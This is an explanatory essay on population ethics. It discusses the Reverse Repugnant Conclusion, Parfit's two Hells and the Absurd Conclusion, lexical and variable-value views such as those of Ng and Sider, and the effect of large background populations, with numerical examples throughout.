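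### The mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion

Mulgan (2002), in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, compares ten billion people in excruciating agony with a vast number of people whose lives are almost worth living. On the Total View, the second world is worse if its population is large enough. Mulgan finds this at least as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion. Carlson (1998), in *Mere addition and the two trilemmas of population ethics*, had already described a choice between three unappealing alternatives as "a kind of mirror image" of a familiar one. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, credits the reverse conclusion to both Carlson and Mulgan.

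The name "Reversed Repugnant Conclusion" can mislead, because Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, use it for a different claim, which is an objection to the Average View. Their claim is that a tiny population can be better than five billion people with good lives if its members are just slightly better off.

Mulgan uses the mirror image against a common defence of the Total View, that lives barely worth living are better than Parfit suggests. If the zero point is high enough, a huge population just above it may not seem so bad. But lives just below zero are then quite good too, which makes it even harder to believe that enough of them would be worse than ten billion people in agony.

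John Broome faces a similar difficulty in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Cullity's review of the book, also titled *Weighing Lives*, explains that Broome separates the level at which a life is worth continuing from the level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. If the second level is well above the first, the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept, because added lives must be fairly good before they count in favour of an outcome. But the "negative repugnant conclusion" is then harder to accept, because the lives that count against an outcome may be worth living.

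The view from the discussion of Hell Three that subtracts 2 from everyone's level ranks ten people in torment at −100 above 1,021 people at +1. The first population scores −1,020 and the second scores −1,021. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

Broome responds by treating the neutral level as vague, so that one outcome is definitely better than another only if it is better at every level in a certain range. Cullity illustrates a problem with this view, using a range from 0 to 10. One world has people at 10, 10, 5 and 5, and another has people at 10, 10 and 1. The first seems clearly better. But its total is higher if the neutral level is 0 (30 to 21) and lower if the level is 10 (−10 to −9), so Broome's view implies that neither world is definitely better. A wider range makes both repugnant conclusions milder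 but leaves more comparisons like this one unsettled.

Parfit doesn't mention the mirror image, but his judgment about the two Hells leads towards it. Suppose we start from Hell Two, take away another day of agony from each life, and multiply the population by a million again. The same reasoning suggests the result is worse still. After 18,262 such steps from Hell One, everyone has half a day of agony in an otherwise neutral life. If every step makes things worse, this final population is worse than Hell One. To resist this conclusion, we would have to find a step at which one day less of agony for each person matters more than multiplying the number of victims by a million.

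Mogensen reports that Blackorby and colleagues cannot see why the mirror image is repugnant, and he gives an argument that may make it easier to accept. Suppose we deny it, and say that some number of tortured lives is worse than *any* number of lousy lives, meaning lives that are only just not worth living. Suppose also that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that lives unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

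A single tortured life must then be worse than any number of lousy lives. If it were no worse than, say, 1,000 of them, then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000, three would be no worse than 3,000, and so on, which contradicts what we supposed.

Mogensen then adds the plausible premise that enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of good ones. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so it must outweigh the good lives too. It would therefore be better to add nobody than to add a trillion wonderful lives and one tortured life. If the future will almost certainly contain a tortured life, this seems to imply that extinction would be better. Mogensen does not endorse that conclusion, and suggests that the argument may be a reason to accept the mirror image after all.

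Another option is to reject the premise about lousy lives. On lexical total utilitarianism, we record each person's well-being as two numbers, one for what is deeply important in a life and one for more trivial goods and bads. We add up each number across people, and in the simplest version we compare the second totals only when the first totals are equal. Lousy lives score zero on the first number and less than zero on the second, so no quantity of them is as bad as one deeply terrible life. This avoids both repugnant conclusions, but it implies that a few sufficiently good lives could justify creating any number of people whose lives are not worth living.

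### From the two Hells to the Absurd Conclusion

Parfit wanted a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so he could not adopt the Total View. By the time he returns to the two Hells in section 138, he has a mixed theory in two parts. The first is the Two-Level Quality View, on which it is bad if everyone is worse off than everyone in the alternative. The second is the Limited Quantity View, on which more happiness makes things better only up to a limit in any period. Parfit supposes that a population of ten billion has effectively reached this limit.

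We could try to limit the badness of suffering in the same way. According to the Limited Suffering Principle, more suffering at any time is bad only until the total reaches some limit. Beyond that point, it is not bad at all if more people endure extreme agony. The principle would let us say that Hell One is worse, but Parfit finds it much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He concludes that an extra person in agony is always just as bad, however many others are suffering. The theory now limits the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering.

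This leads to what Parfit, developing an argument by Richard Sikora, calls the Ridiculous Conclusion. Suppose that happiness counts only up to 1,000 billion units. Ten billion people who each have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering score 900 billion. If 400 billion people each have 500 units of happiness and only 5 of suffering, their happiness still counts for 1,000 billion, but their suffering counts for 2,000 billion, so they score −1,000 billion. The theory also gives some weight to their higher quality of life, but that weight does not grow with the population, so a large enough population must rank worse even though everyone in it is much better off.

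Parfit revises his view by distinguishing compensated suffering, which occurs in a life worth living, from uncompensated suffering, which occurs in a life not worth living. He now claims that it is bad if someone with a good life suffers more, but not if there is more suffering only because there are more people with good lives. It would still have been better if these people had suffered less, because their quality of life would have been higher.

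Parfit distinguishes the value of a life to the person living it from the value it adds to the outcome. In these extra lives, the happiness outweighs the suffering for the person, so the suffering does not make the outcome worse, but the life does not make the outcome better either. This answers the possible objection that the happiness cannot outweigh the suffering if it has no further value.

The repair avoids the Ridiculous Conclusion but still sets no limit on how bad uncompensated suffering can be. Parfit imagines many Earth-like planets where nearly everyone's life is far better than ours. One person in every ten billion has a disease that causes suffering and makes life not worth living. This proportion is much lower than in the actual world, so a moderately large population of this kind could contain fewer such people than ours does, and would clearly be better. But as the population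 grows, the number of victims keeps rising while the value of the good lives stays at its limit.

Suppose that the good lives in any century can be worth at most 100, that ten billion good lives reach this limit, and that each victim's life counts as −1. If ten billion people and one victim live in each of 1,000 centuries, every century scores 99 and the total is 99,000. If the same people all live in a single century, the good lives are worth 100 and the 1,000 victims count as −1,000, for a total of −900. The same lives are very good when spread over many centuries and very bad when all lived in one, which Parfit calls the Absurd Conclusion. He considers whether inequality within a generation might be worse than inequality between generations, but one person in each ten billion is much worse off in both outcomes.

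We could remove the effect of timing by applying one limit to the whole of history. In this example, both outcomes would then score −900, so a long future in which almost everyone flourishes would be worse than no future, which seems no easier to believe. Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, argues that Parfit's case against the Limited Quantity View fails, but rejects that view and many other utilitarian views because of a more general objection.

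### The Valueless Level and the Lexical View

Parfit traces the Absurd Conclusion to the asymmetry of limiting the value of good lives but not the badness of suffering. He refuses to limit the badness of suffering, so he removes the limit on the value of good lives. He then needs another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and considers two.

The first is the Valueless Level, below which lives may be worth living for the people who live them, but adding them does not make the outcome better. Parfit supposes that the value of adding a life declines gradually as its quality falls toward this level. Above the level, there is no limit to the total value that extra lives can add. The Absurd Conclusion no longer follows, because nearly everyone on the Earth-like planets is well above the Valueless Level, and their lives outweigh those of the few victims.

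Suppose, though, that the Valueless Level is 10, and that the future contains ten billion people at level 9 for every person whose life is worse than nothing. The people at level 9 add no value, while each life worse than nothing makes the outcome worse. If there are enough of these bad lives, it would be better if there were no future people. The theory also implies that enough people barely above level 10 would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Raising the level makes this second result less repugnant but the first more absurd, because people with lives better than those at level 9 would then also add no value.

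Parfit (2016) describes a further problem for a view on which some range of lives worth living has no value. Such a view implies that it would not be worse if the people in that range had lives barely worth living rather than reasonably good ones, which he calls the Callous Conclusion. The 1984 theory can avoid this conclusion because the Valueless Level applies only to the value of *extra* lives, and the Two-Level Quality View still applies to lives below that level.

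The other option is the Lexical View, on which every extra life worth living makes the outcome better, but no number of "Mediocre" lives has as much value as one "Blissful" life. Parfit compares this with Cardinal Newman's belief that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin. He thinks such a view is plausible when we compare the lives of pigs with the life of Socrates, but here it has to apply to different human lives.

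The view that ten billion Mediocre lives have less value than one Blissful life leads to similar trouble. On this view, a single life of suffering can outweigh all ten billion Mediocre lives, so a future with one such victim for every ten billion Mediocre lives would again be worse than one with no people. Parfit concludes that both options only partly solve the problem.

The Lexical View doesn't rule out the mirror image either, because Parfit applies it only to lives worth living. We could add that no number of slightly bad lives is as bad as one life of agony. But we would again have to explain where in the long series of steps from Hell One a single day makes such a difference.

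### Counting each extra life for less

Variable-value views are another compromise. They resemble the Total View when the population is small and the Average View when it is large. Thomas Hurka introduced the idea in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng and Theodore Sider later developed exact versions, which Arrhenius describes and criticises.

On Ng's version, we multiply the average by a weight that grows more slowly than the population. The first person adds 1 to the weight, the second adds k, the third adds k², and so on, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, the value of a population of n people is

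average × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

The weight can never exceed 10, so ten million people count as at most ten. The table applies this formula to the two Hells and to a version of Hell One with 100 people, counting each day of agony as −1.

| | Average | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell One, 10 people | −18,262.5 | 6.51 | −118,948 |
| Hell One, 100 people | −18,262.5 | 9.9997 | −182,620 |
| Hell Two, 10,000,000 people | −18,261.5 | 10.0000 | −182,615 |

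On Ng's view, as on Parfit's, Hell Two is worse than Hell One in the original pair, but only about 1.5 times as bad. With 100 people in Hell One, Hell Two is slightly better, even though it still has 100,000 times as many victims. The ranking reverses once Hell One contains 94 people, because the weight is then so close to its limit that the one-day difference in suffering decides the comparison.

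If k is closer to 1, the problem still arises, but only with larger populations. If k is 0.99999999, the ranking changes when the smaller Hell has about 981 million people and the larger one has, say, a million times as many. Ng recommends a value close to 1, but Arrhenius points out that the view then behaves more like the Total View and leads to conclusions similar to the Repugnant Conclusion.

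Arrhenius also uses Hell Three against Ng. In the earlier example with five tyrants, the births raise the average from −99.25 to −99.125. The weight is already almost 10, so the value rises from about −992.5 to −991.25, and the births are an improvement. Arrhenius proves that for any k and any negative level, adding some bad life would be better. This happens even in tiny populations. If one person is at −100 and k is 0.9, adding a child at −5 brings the average to −52.5 and the weight to 1.9, so the value rises from −100 to −99.75.

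Sider's formula ranks good and bad lives separately. The best good life and the worst bad life each count in full, and the lives after them in each list count for less and less. Adding a bad life now always makes things worse, but the births in Hell Three do so only by a minuscule amount, because the children come after 995 victims in the list. Everyone in Hell One is equally badly off, as is everyone in Hell Two, so Sider's formula gives these Hells the same values as Ng's does, and Hell Two is still better than the 100-person version of Hell One.

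Arrhenius credits Krister Bykvist with another objection. Suppose that 1,000 people are at −100, and we can add one person at +1 and another at −100. The happy person is first in the list of good lives and adds a full point, while the extra person at −100 subtracts almost nothing. The formula therefore implies that adding both is better than adding neither. Sider does not endorse the formula, because of its extreme implications for how well-being should be distributed.

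An obvious repair is to discount only good lives and add up bad lives in full. The repaired view matches the Total View in the two Hells, where there are no good lives. But it combines limited good with unlimited bad, the combination that led Parfit to the Absurd Conclusion. If k is 0.9, any number of lives at +100 are together worth at most 1,000, so eleven lives at −100 make the world bad however many good lives it contains. If we apply the limit separately to each century, the value of the same lives again depends on when people live them.

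In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) question the reason for adopting variable-value views. They assume that adding good lives is an improvement in some very undemanding cases, and they use plausible estimates of how many people live over time and how well off they are. On these assumptions, variable-value views imply conclusions that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the Total View because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

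### What if most of the population is elsewhere?

The examples so far include few or no people outside the Hells. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when there is a large enough "background population" that our choices do not affect, many views that do not simply add up the value of each life give nearly the same rankings as views that do. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

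The Average View comes to resemble the view that subtracts 2 from everyone's level, except that the background average takes the place of the 2. If m people at levels w₁ to wₘ join N people with an average of A, the average changes by

[(w₁ − A) + … + (wₘ − A)] / (N + m).

When N is enormous compared with m, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do, so the sum in brackets determines the ranking. The same is true of Ng's view, because the weight in that view has already reached its limit.

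Both views therefore come close to the Total View if the background average is zero. This is why the Average View ranked Hell Two as much worse when earlier generations were added to the two Hells. The results are stranger if the background average is negative.

Suppose the background average is −10. 100 people with excellent lives at +90 would each be 100 above that average, for a total of 10,000. 10,001 people at −9 would each be 1 above it, for a total of 10,001. On the Average View, with a large enough background population, it is therefore better to add the people whose lives are worse than nothing.

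A negative average may be plausible if animals count. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish, and notes that many wild species produce huge numbers of young that die almost immediately. He finds it disturbingly plausible that most sentient animals have lives not worth living, although other researchers dispute this. He adds that lives so short and with so little consciousness may be only barely worse than nothing. If so, the background average would be just below zero, and the Average View would rank additions to the population almost as the Total View does.
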